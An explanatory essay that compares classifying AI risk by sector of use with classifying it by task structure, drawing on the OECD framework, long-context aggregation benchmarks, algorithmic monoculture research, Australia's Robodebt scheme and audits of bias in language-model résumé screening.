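# Classifying AI risk by task structure rather than by sector of use

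## What sector labels and task labels describe

AI risk classification sorts AI systems into groups so that regulators, buyers and developers can give the closest attention to those that could do the most harm. Most rules sort systems by field of use. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lists many of its high-risk uses under headings such as employment, education and law enforcement. The alternative is to sort systems by the task they perform, whatever the field. It then matters whether a system reduces many records to one score, whether it ranks people or writes text, and how much of the decision remains open once it has finished. The two approaches often group the same systems differently.

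This section uses four invented but ordinary systems as examples. A hospital uses one program to draft letters to patients about appointments and aftercare, and another to rank the people waiting in its emergency department by urgency. A recruitment firm uses one program to draft letters to job applicants, and another to rank the applicants so that recruiters can read from the top.

| | Health | Employment |
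|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters | Hospital letter-drafter | Recruitment letter-drafter |
| Ranks people | Hospital triage ranker | Recruitment ranker |

Sorting by sector groups the systems by column, so one rule covers both hospital systems and another covers both recruitment systems. Sorting by task groups them by row. Both approaches make some sense. The two hospital systems deal with the same patients, but the triage ranker fails in much the same way as the recruitment ranker, by placing someone near the bottom who belongs near the top. Staff may never get to that person, whereas a bad letter at least reaches a reader.

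### The terms and the question

A sector label describes a system by its field of use, which is a wider category than industry. For example, a hospital belongs to the health industry, but if it uses a system to rank applicants for nursing posts, that system's field of use is employment. Some writers call the field of use a "domain", which can be confusing because *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large catalogue of published AI risks, uses "domain" for seven kinds of hazard or harm, such as misinformation.

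Task structure means the properties of the work that one can state without naming the field. Five matter most:

- The number of inputs is how many separate items the system draws on for one output. A letter-drafter may need a single appointment record, while a ranker may need hundreds of CVs.
- Aggregation is the combining of many inputs into one output, such as a summary, a total or a score.
- The form of the output is either ranking, which orders, scores or filters a given set of people or options, or generating, which produces new text, images, code or other content. Some systems do both.
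- The degree of influence is how far the output settles the decision, from supplying information to acting alone.
- Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost somebody can undo an action or its harm.

Reversibility fits the list awkwardly because it depends on the field as much as on the task. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools), covers both whether the data can be restored and whether the consequences can be undone. A nurse can correct a mistaken triage order with a click, but the patient has still waited two hours. How much that delay matters depends on what was wrong with the patient.

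A failure is an output or action that is wrong for the job, whether or not it hurts anyone. Likelihood is the chance that a given use ends in failure, and severity is how bad the harm is once a failure has happened. Exposure is how much people use a kind of system. Together they give the total harm to expect:

expected harm = exposure × likelihood × average severity

Suppose the hospital's letter-drafter runs 10,000 times a month, the triage ranker runs 500 times, and each fails once in a hundred uses. The drafter produces 100 failures and the ranker five. A simple count would make the drafter look twenty times worse, although these figures don't measure severity. Anyone reading a database of AI incidents (reported cases of harm or near-harm) faces this problem.

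An assessor can compare the two labels by asking whether each one improves a prediction of severity when the other is already known. Let S be severity, D sector and T task, and count only cases in which a failure has happened. Knowing the task improves the prediction if E[S | D, T], the average severity given both labels, differs from E[S | D]. Knowing the sector improves it if E[S | D, T] differs from E[S | T].

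Made-up scores from 1 to 5 illustrate the possible answers. If failures average 4 for both hospital systems and 2 for both recruitment systems, an assessor needs only the sector. If they average 4 for both rankers and 2 for both drafters, the sector adds nothing. If they average 5 for the triage ranker and 2 for the other systems, the assessor needs both labels to identify the dangerous system.

A comparison of sector labels with task labels is fair only if the two sets are about equally detailed. A list of twenty sectors has more chances to fit past cases than a list of five tasks, even if sector is not the better guide to risk. Very detailed labels, such as "emergency triage" and "credit scoring", also name both a field and a task, so a rule at that level of detail already uses both kinds of information.

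Testing whether task structure predicts severity requires a severity scale that refers only to the harm. *AURA-Eval* separates how intense a harm is from how many people it reaches, so leaked credentials score the same for intensity whether one person receives them or a thousand. Other schemes include features of the task in the score. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways agents fail, rates severity on the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy at the time and the chance of detecting the failure beforehand. These ratings are explicitly illustrative and may be a sensible guide for engineers, but anyone who used them for this test would find that task structure predicts severity because it was already part of the score. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, goes some way towards a scale based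 only on harm by using one severity scale for physical, financial, psychological and societal harm.

### Schemes that record both

Sorting AI systems by sector or by task is not new. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) surveyed existing schemes and found that some sorted systems by technique or by the kind of problem they solve, and others by degree of automation, often at the expense of application and impact. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels of potential harm, with no special measures at the lowest level and a partial or complete ban at the highest.

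Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, grouped such schemes into three models. A Switch sorts systems by whether they meet the conditions for extra oversight. A Ladder has tiers, like the German commission's five levels, with heavier duties at higher tiers. A Matrix describes a system along several dimensions. They judged the models by whether they fit their purpose, whether ordinary staff can apply them easily and whether they stay stable as technology changes, and none did best on all three. A Switch is easy to use but tends to cover too many systems or too few. A Ladder fits its purpose and stays stable, but somebody must assess each system's risk before placing it. A Matrix captures the most information, but it takes the most work to fill in and its categories become outdated faster.

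The models also nest, since a Switch is a Ladder with two rungs and a Ladder is a Matrix with one dimension. The dispute between sector and task is therefore over which facts about a system should decide its rung, not over which model to use.

Mökander and colleagues don't clearly separate task from sector. They follow the usual practice of combining likelihood with severity, and add that severity typically depends on the system's task and the possible outcomes. Their examples range from consumer recommendations, which are mild, to job recruitment and medical interventions, which are serious. But a shop's recommender and a recruiter's ranker do nearly the same task, putting a set of options in order, and differ in the field where they are used.

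The best-known classification scheme, the OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems (2022), records sector and task separately. It has five dimensions: People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI Model, and Task & Output. Sector falls under Economic Context, where users pick from the 21 top-level sections of a standard international list of industries. The same dimension has a separate entry for business function, because uses such as recruitment occur in every industry. Users also record there how widely the system is deployed and whether a disruption would affect essential services.

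Task & Output has seven tasks: recognition, event detection, forecasting, personalisation, interaction support, goal-driven optimisation and reasoning with knowledge structures. It also has four levels of autonomy, adapted from aviation research. At the lowest level, a human can use or ignore the output. At the second, the system acts if a human agrees. At the third, the system acts unless a human vetoes it. At the highest, the system acts with no human involved.

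The OECD framework only partly matches the five task properties. Autonomy corresponds closely to degree of influence. Reversibility appears under People & Planet, as one of the ways users may escape a system's output. Task & Output has no entry for aggregation, and ranking appears only as the usual output of personalisation. The recruitment ranker does not clearly fit any one category, because the OECD lists recruitment systems under reasoning with knowledge structures but elsewhere uses support for hiring decisions as an example of forecasting.

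The framework also describes systems without ranking them by risk. In its worked examples, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, has high autonomy and no effect on anybody's rights. A credit-scoring system has low autonomy, but the people it scores cannot opt out, and it may affect their equality and economic rights. The OECD left risk assessment as a next step and listed some typical criteria for it, one of which covers both the seriousness and the probability of an impact.

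The task entries were also harder to fill in. In the OECD's public consultation, 151 people each fully classified one of seven systems. Average agreement was 70% on risks to human rights and 56% on the level of autonomy, with three possible answers in each case. Aiken tested a draft of the OECD framework and three simpler ones on more than 360 people, who made over 1,800 classifications. These participants also did better on impact than on autonomy, and better on the context of deployment than on technical traits. They placed systems more reliably when the levels of autonomy were called "action", "decision" and "perception" rather than "high", "medium" and "low". A label that people cannot apply consistently will predict severity poorly, even where the property it describes matters a great deal.

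### The case for the sector

Stakes are the main argument for starting with the sector. The OECD compares a forecasting algorithm that improves logistics with one that supports hiring decisions. The task is the same, but an error in the first might send out a half-empty lorry, and an error in the second can cost somebody a job. It reasons in the same way about GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model: an application for creative writing calls for different treatment from one that gives medical advice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the most capable AI systems, has a separate axis for fields such as biological design and aviation, on the ground that one capability has different worst cases in different fields. (It has another axis for autonomy, so the field alone was evidently not enough.)

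The sector also identifies the people affected, such as patients, job applicants or defendants, and often points to law that already protects them. In 2023 the British government wanted existing regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority, to handle AI with the powers they already had, according to the BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator*. But these three regulators deal with unsafe work, discrimination and unfair markets across many industries rather than in a single sector, so sectors match existing law less closely than the argument suggests.

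Sector labels don't capture the variety of uses within a sector. The OECD, for example, does not count administrative time-tracking software as critical merely because a hospital uses it. The British plan avoided rules for whole sectors for a similar reason. The Center for Data Innovation's *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023) explains that the plan focused on specific uses, such as medical diagnostics or clothing returns, which combine a field and a task, because systems in one sector carry different degrees of risk.

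### The case for the task

The argument for task labels is that systems doing the same work tend to fail in the same way. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) studied one kind of work across many fields: making decisions about people based on predictions of how their lives will turn out. According to *AI cannot predict the future*, they read 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of data-science competitions and collected 47 real applications. They picked the eight most consequential and read over 100 papers on the shortcomings of AI in decisions about people. The same flaws kept recurring, and better technology would not easily fix them. If that is right, a regulator who has seen such a system fail in one field knows a good deal about what to look for in another.

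Labeling systems by task is also practical. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) sorted more than 13,000 AI applications by the main activity each performs or helps with, stated as a verb and an object. It used an automated process and tested whether that process agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases because the consequences were large, so the cases cannot show that the task predicts severity. A model that predicts which shoppers will return a coat could share many of the flaws and hurt hardly anyone. Recurring flaws are mainly evidence about how likely failures are and what form they take.

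The form of a failure affects severity only if it changes how far the harm spreads, how long it goes unnoticed or whether anyone can undo it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which sets out a scheme for insuring AI agents, scores how irreversible an action is before applying any weights for the field. The form of a failure can plausibly affect spread too. A recruitment ranker that marks down gaps in a CV does so for every applicant with a gap, at every firm that buys it. This is a shared failure, meaning the same error repeated across many cases that rely on one system. A wrong date in a drafted letter normally affects one person, but if the error is in the template, everyone who is sent the letter gets the wrong date.

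## How errors grow with the number of inputs and with aggregation

The number of inputs and aggregation are separate properties, although a system that takes in many items usually also combines them. Each extra input adds another chance for a mistake, while aggregation determines whether the mistakes cancel, add up or become hidden.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a hospital system reads discharge letters, notes each patient's drug allergies and gets one letter in a hundred wrong. Write p for the error rate per letter and n for the number of letters. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one letter makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, then

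chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Letters | Chance of at least one error | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 2 |

To bring the risk for 200 letters back down to 1%, the system could misread only about one letter in 20,000.

In practice, errors often come in batches, for example because the system can't handle one clinic's letter format. In the extreme case, all 200 letters go right or wrong together. The chance of any error is then only 1%, but an error means 200 wrong letters. Correlation therefore changes how errors cluster but not their expected number, which is still two.

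How much a single error matters depends on the task. A search through 200 contracts for the one that forbids a sale fails completely if the system misses that contract. An average is more forgiving. Let σ be the typical error (the standard deviation) of one item and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two items. The typical error of the average is then

σ × √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

If a system estimates 200 invoices and is typically off by £100 on each, the average is off by about £7 when the errors are independent, because they mostly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is off by about £32, and adding more invoices barely helps because the error cannot fall below £31.60. With perfect correlation, the average is off by the full £100. The total has the same relative error as the average, but its error in pounds is 200 times as large. That is about £1,400 if the errors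 are independent and £20,000 if they are perfectly correlated.

### Language models given long inputs

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models aggregate information. The synthetic half of the benchmark joins short texts from ten existing datasets, such as text messages that are spam or not spam, into one long document without the labels. Each text is easy to classify by itself, but the questions are about the whole collection, such as which label is most common or whether one label became more frequent after a certain date. A few misread messages will rarely change which label is most common, but they will change an exact count. The benchmark gives partial credit for counts, scoring an answer 0.75 if it is off by one and 0.56 if it is off by two.

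Scores fell steeply as the documents grew. As length increased from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped from 90.94 to 62.42 and GPT-5's from 85.56 to 46.36. At the average message length in the spam dataset, that is an increase from roughly 130 text messages to more than 2,000.

A further experiment suggests that most of these errors arose in finding and combining the items, rather than from compounding. Bertsch and colleagues gave four of the models the correct label next to every text, so the models only had to find the relevant items and count them. If misread items had been accumulating, the labels should have raised scores a great deal, especially in the longest documents. They raised scores by between 0.79 and 10.9 points, with no consistently larger gain for longer inputs. The formula for the chance of at least one error assumes that the combining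 step is perfect, but it was the weakest step for these models.

Some points were also lost to missing answers. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output allowance before answering 45% of the questions. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, attempting 32% of the questions at that length and getting 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5 scored much higher on the benchmark, but it gave wrong answers to about 46% of all the questions, compared with about 15% for GPT-5.2. A user can see that an answer is missing and count by hand, so the lower-scoring model may be safer for someone who acts on the output.

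Newer models and better tools have since raised the scores. In September 2026, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 Oolong questions at 128,000 tokens for *LongHarness Bench*. It scored 64% when it read the document directly, and between 70% and 86% with four different harnesses (software that gives a model files, tools and repeated calls). The best harness was also the cheapest, at $0.22 a question compared with $0.69 for direct reading. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is more than ten points either way, but *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the older GPT-5, from 59.22% when it read everything at once to 71.75% as a coding agent. Pham and colleagues point out that Oolong suits the simple strategy of classifying each record separately and then adding up the results. If ordinary code does the adding, the errors in combining results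 should largely disappear, but the errors from misread records would remain, and those do compound.

OpenAI has released newer models since, but models still had room to improve on the benchmark in October 2026, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Input length is only one source of difficulty. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), the leading models did well on several baseline tasks at around 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed when the researchers made the tasks harder in other ways.

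Pham and colleagues' own tasks are a better match for work in which one error spoils the result. In one task, a model gets 700 memos containing 2,500 statements and must find the 15 memos that contradict facts established elsewhere. An answer is correct only if it lists exactly those 15. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this 44% of the time by direct reading. If each memo were an independent decision, an accuracy of 99.88% per memo would produce that result, though the decisions aren't really independent because the same facts bear on many memos. With a harness called mini-swe-agent, the same model put the facts into a table, checked them with a script and succeeded every time. With another harness, OpenCode, it often reread the memos and succeeded 10% of the time.

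The inputs, the model and the question were the same in all three cases, but the success rate ranged from 10% to 100%. A form that recorded only "700 inputs, aggregated" would therefore give an assessor little information about even the likelihood of failure. The assessor would also want to know how the system combines the inputs.

### Why aggregation hides errors

A reader can notice a wrong entry in a list of 200 allergies. Once the system has reduced the list to "14 patients are allergic to penicillin", the reader can't tell whether the number should be 15 without going back to the letters.

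Invented details in a summary are easier to catch than omissions. A reader who doubts that a listed operation took place can look for it in the record. If the summary leaves out a real operation, the reader has nothing to doubt, and only someone who reads the whole record will find the gap.

Early work on summarising several documents at once focused on content that the models made up. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had five language models, now several generations old, summarise the information on a given topic in sets of news articles and conversations. On average, up to 75% of the content of a summary had no support in the documents, and the unsupported content was more likely to come towards the end.

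Omission is now the larger problem for the leading models, at least in medical records. Wisedocs, which sells document software to insurers and medical reviewers, built a benchmark of ten synthetic patient cases, each with 50 to 150 medical summaries (*Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work*). The harder questions, such as why a patient has not gone back to work, require the whole case. Three language models grade each answer by majority vote. The first version partly mixed up wrong answers with incomplete ones. In August 2026, Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* set out a revision that grades accuracy and completeness separately: an answer is accurate if nothing in it is wrong, and complete if nothing important is missing.

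GPT-5.6 Sol was accurate 92.5% of the time but complete only 27.6% of the time. Of the model configurations tested, 26 scored above 80% for accuracy and three did for completeness. The best of those three, a version of Claude Opus 5, scored 86.1% for completeness and 88.6% for accuracy, but passed overall on only 59.4% of questions. The grading is somewhat unreliable, because two of the three grading models agreed on accuracy only 62.3% of the time even after Wisedocs had recalibrated them, but this is unlikely to explain the 65-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores.

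The live leaderboard for the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, includes newer models. Its best scores are 98.9% for accuracy, 64.8% for completeness and 43.9% for passing overall, each from a different model. The completeness figure is well below the one Wisedocs reported in August, so the two sets of scores evidently aren't comparable. The gap between accuracy and completeness appears in both sets.

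Wisedocs also padded the cases with irrelevant forms, up to several pages for each real one, and found only a small effect, mostly on smaller models. So the difficulty comes from how many parts of the input matter to the answer rather than from its length, and "number of inputs" should mean the number of items that bear on the output.

Spot checks often miss rare, scattered errors. If two letters out of 200 are wrong and a nurse rereads 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 19%. Rereading all 200 would work, but then the system would save no time. Correlated errors do more damage at once, but they are easier to find with a spot check, provided that the checker doesn't make the same mistake. If the system misreads every letter from one clinic, and that clinic sent 60 of the 200, a random check of 20 letters will almost certainly turn up at least one error.

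### Shared failure

A shared failure can come from one system that handles many cases, or from several similar systems. Economists and computer scientists call the first arrangement algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even in normal conditions, whereas the analogy suggests it is fine until something unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list.

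If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the runner-up on the shared list, whereas if both use their own evaluators, it gets its own first choice unless the first firm has already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second firm therefore benefits from an independent ranking. They also assume that the second firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because the first firm is then more likely to pass over a good candidate.

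Let U_A be the expected value of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm, and U_H the expected value when it uses humans. Let U_AH be the expected value of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used humans, with the other pairs defined the same way. The proof has three steps.

- If the algorithm is only as accurate as the humans, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own evaluators. As the algorithm improves, that advantage shrinks, until at some level of accuracy the firm is indifferent: U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.
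- The left side is also the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. When both use humans the total is U_H + U_HH, which is larger, because U_HH is greater than U_AH by the second assumption.
- If the algorithm is very slightly better than that, each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, and the two firms' hires are still worse in total than if both had used humans.

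The effect is small in a simple example with three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates in the wrong order. Human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If two firms both use human evaluators, their hires are worth 4.48 in total on average. If both use the algorithm, the total is 4.47, a quarter of one per cent lower, even though the algorithm is more accurate and neither firm would gain by being the only one to switch back. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves open whether this holds in other models.

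Total welfare can hide what happens to individuals, however. An applicant whom the shared algorithm misjudges loses both jobs at once.

Buying from different vendors helps only if their systems make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice results, covering 349 and 71 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the agreement may come from the questions. But models from the same company agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the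 company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, with no publicly stated link between them.

Correlated errors also weaken automated checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 language models and 60 real résumés. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of them may have suited the job badly. When each firm was also limited to one hire, the applicants who got jobs under a single shared model ended up at firms they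 liked better, because they had several offers to choose from. Shared errors therefore caused the same few people to be rejected everywhere, but didn't make applicants worse off on average.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-documented shared failure in public administration. Between July 2015 and November 2019 (dates from Mortgage Business), the government used simple automated arithmetic rather than machine learning to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

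Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme relied heavily on annual income spread evenly over the year. For example, someone might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income would be $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the average implies an overpayment of $175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $2,275 altogether, even though the person earned nothing in those fortnights and owed nothing.

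The annual total in this example is correct. The error comes from undoing the aggregation, because a yearly figure doesn't show which fortnights the money arrived in. Over the whole year the errors cancel, with each working fortnight $500 too low and each fortnight on benefits $500 too high. But a benefits check covers only the fortnights on benefits, and people mostly claim when their earnings are below their own average. The remaining errors were therefore in the same direction, and processing more people could not cancel them. Peter Whiteford, who prepared a report for the public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

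The best-known figures predate the inquiry and appear in *Accountability and justice*, which argued for holding it. The paper estimated that illegitimate debts totalling $1.73 billion were raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. That is about $4,000 of false debt per person and $2,000 for each person pursued.

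Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface to the inquiry's report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and made many people feel like criminals.

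Robodebt only partly fits the account of hidden errors, because its errors were detected years before they were corrected. Officials could not have seen from the total of debts raised that many were false, but the people who got the letters were much better placed to know. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, but this could not undo the distress.

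Counting the inputs would not have flagged the scheme as risky either, since the calculation could run on a single annual income figure for each person. The failure was so large because the scheme applied one wrong rule to several hundred thousand people.

### Whether these properties predict severity

Whether shared failure predicts severity depends partly on what counts as one failure. If Robodebt was a single failure, it did $1.73 billion of damage, and shared failure looks like a strong predictor of severity. If each false debt was a separate failure, there were about 433,000 of them at about $4,000 each, and sharing predicts only their number. An assessor can calculate expected harm with either count, as long as they use the same one for likelihood and severity. *AURA-Eval* avoids the problem by scoring the intensity of a harm separately from its breadth.

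How badly Robodebt harmed each person depended mostly on the sector, welfare. If a shop used the same averaging to calculate loyalty points, it would be wrong just as often and for just as many people, but each customer would lose only a few pounds' worth of points. If the welfare agency had instead checked payslips fortnight by fortnight, there would have been far fewer false debts, but each one would have hurt its recipient about as much.

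The benchmarks measure wrong answers, not harm, so they aren't enough to determine how risky a task is. For example, part of Oolong consists of counting dice rolls in transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. GPT-5 scored only 36.53 on the longest inputs in the main results, but miscounting those rolls harms nobody.

Still, hidden and shared errors can make things worse for an individual. A hidden error has longer to do damage, so a false debt may grow or a patient may take the wrong drug for months. Shared errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. If twenty wrong rejections are spread across twenty job applicants, most will find another interview, but if all twenty fall on one applicant, that person may be out of work for a year. Averaging has the opposite effect, because one misread item among 200 changes the result very little.

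The size of these effects is an open question. A direct test would take people in the same field who suffered the same kind of wrong decision and compare the harm from shared failures with the harm from isolated ones. Kim and colleagues came closest by simulating which applicants get no interviews at all, but a simulation on public résumés can't measure the harm to those applicants.

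## Ranking people or options versus generating text and images

Whether a system ranks or generates affects who can notice its mistakes, as the triage ranker and the letter-drafter illustrated.

### How a cut-off magnifies small errors

A ranking system starts with a fixed set of candidates, scores each one and sorts them by score. The cut-off may be a minimum score or the point where the reader stops. A yes-or-no filter skips the sorting but still has a cut-off.

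Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter has time to read only the 50 CVs that an AI system scores highest. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so an applicant needs about 76.4 points to get into the top 50. The applicants fall into two equally qualified groups of 500, and each group would normally supply about 25 of the 50. If the system takes two points off everyone in one group, perhaps because it misreads their CV layout, the cut-off falls to about 75.5, and the recruiter reads about 20 CVs from that group and 30 from the other.

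A two-point deduction would be easy to miss in the averages, since two randomly chosen applicants typically differ by about 11 points. But near the cut-off, it leaves one group with only two thirds of the other's chance of reaching the recruiter. The effect weakens if the recruiter reads further down the list. With 500 CVs read, the split would be 270 to 230, which gives one group 85% of the other's chance. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common American rule of thumb that treats anything below 80% as a sign of discrimination. The same system with the same error would therefore pass or fail this test depending on how many CVs the recruiter reads.

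When the recruiter reads 50, only about five people drop off the list, and about as many others, whose correct scores are at most two points lower, take their places. The employer loses almost nothing, but those who drop off lose the whole opportunity. That opportunity may be small, since a place on the list gives an average 2% chance of being hired if one of the 50 gets the job.

None of the five is likely to find out. They get the same rejection or silence as the other 945 people below the cut-off, and they can't see their own scores or anyone else's CV. The employer doesn't know either, because it can see how the person it hired performs but not how the 950 unread applicants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A ranker that finds adequate people will therefore look successful however many better ones it leaves out. A random check of 50 rejected CVs would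 have only about a 24% chance of including one of the five, and the recruiter would still have to recognise that the CV deserved a place.

### How generated errors come to light

A system that generates text or images has no fixed set of options to choose from. The number of possible outputs is practically unlimited, so nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. But the errors appear in the output, where people can check for them. A patient whose letter names the wrong clinic can ring the hospital, and a lawyer can look up a cited case.

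Readers may not check generated text for errors. A language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, so a wrong date looks the same as a correct one. To catch the error, the reader needs a reason to doubt the text and an independent source to check it against.

The same ability helps people who want to deceive. A model that drafts convincing hospital letters can draft them for a fraudster, and voice and image generators can imitate a relative or a company director. Generated media appears in a large share of recorded AI incidents, but many of these are not failures as defined earlier, because the system produced what its user wanted. Multiplying exposure by the likelihood and severity of failure leaves this harm out, so an assessor has to estimate misuse separately.

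### Audits of language models on CVs

Researchers audit rankers by submitting résumés that are identical except for a detail that shouldn't matter, usually the name. Wilson and Caliskan's influential early study of language models, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), added names to 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. It used three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. The 10% of résumés most similar to a job description made the shortlist. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men had an advantage over Black men in every test.

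The result depended heavily on the choice of names. The White names in the main tests appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, roughly in line with the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the pattern reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

The 85.1% figure also measures how often a preference appeared, not how large it was. In 2026, Wilson and colleagues reanalyzed the data to separate frequency from size. For one of the models, they compared the selection rates of White men and Black men in the top 50 candidates for each job, dividing the lower rate by the higher. The ratio averaged 0.763, equivalent to about 28 places for one group and 22 for the other, but ranged from 0.042 to 1 across individual screenings. It was below 0.8 in 55.4% of screenings and below 0.666, a stricter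 threshold based on statistical significance, in 20.7%.

Some of these gaps would arise by chance. If coin tosses filled the 50 places, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time and below 0.666 about 12% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the candidates in the study were copies of a few hundred résumés under different names rather than independent people. Still, it suggests that 55.4% considerably overstates how often bias caused the gap.

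*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes studies from 2025 that found different biases in how language models assess job candidates. An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and that interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

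The largest comparison across generations of models suggests that newer models no longer prefer White names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often, similar to the gap that a large field experiment found among employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

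Keita and colleagues nevertheless found a gap in favour of men when they asked models for salary estimates instead of interview decisions. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and gave them to five fairly old models. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A smaller experiment separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

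Irrelevant details may affect a ranking more than a candidate's identity does. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no name bias in four models tested on 210 résumés. But when the models compared two résumés at a time, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one they chose.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and presented the same facts about each one in five ways, for example as bullet points, as paragraphs or with a garbled layout. Small open models scored each version separately. Depending on the model, changing the presentation changed the outcome in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates. The most accurate model ranked the stronger candidate higher 78.1% of the time, but its outcomes still changed in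 29.6% of comparisons. These figures include ties that became wins, and a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so not every change was unfair. Much larger models may also be more consistent. But the deduction for layout in the cut-off example is evidently a realistic kind of error.

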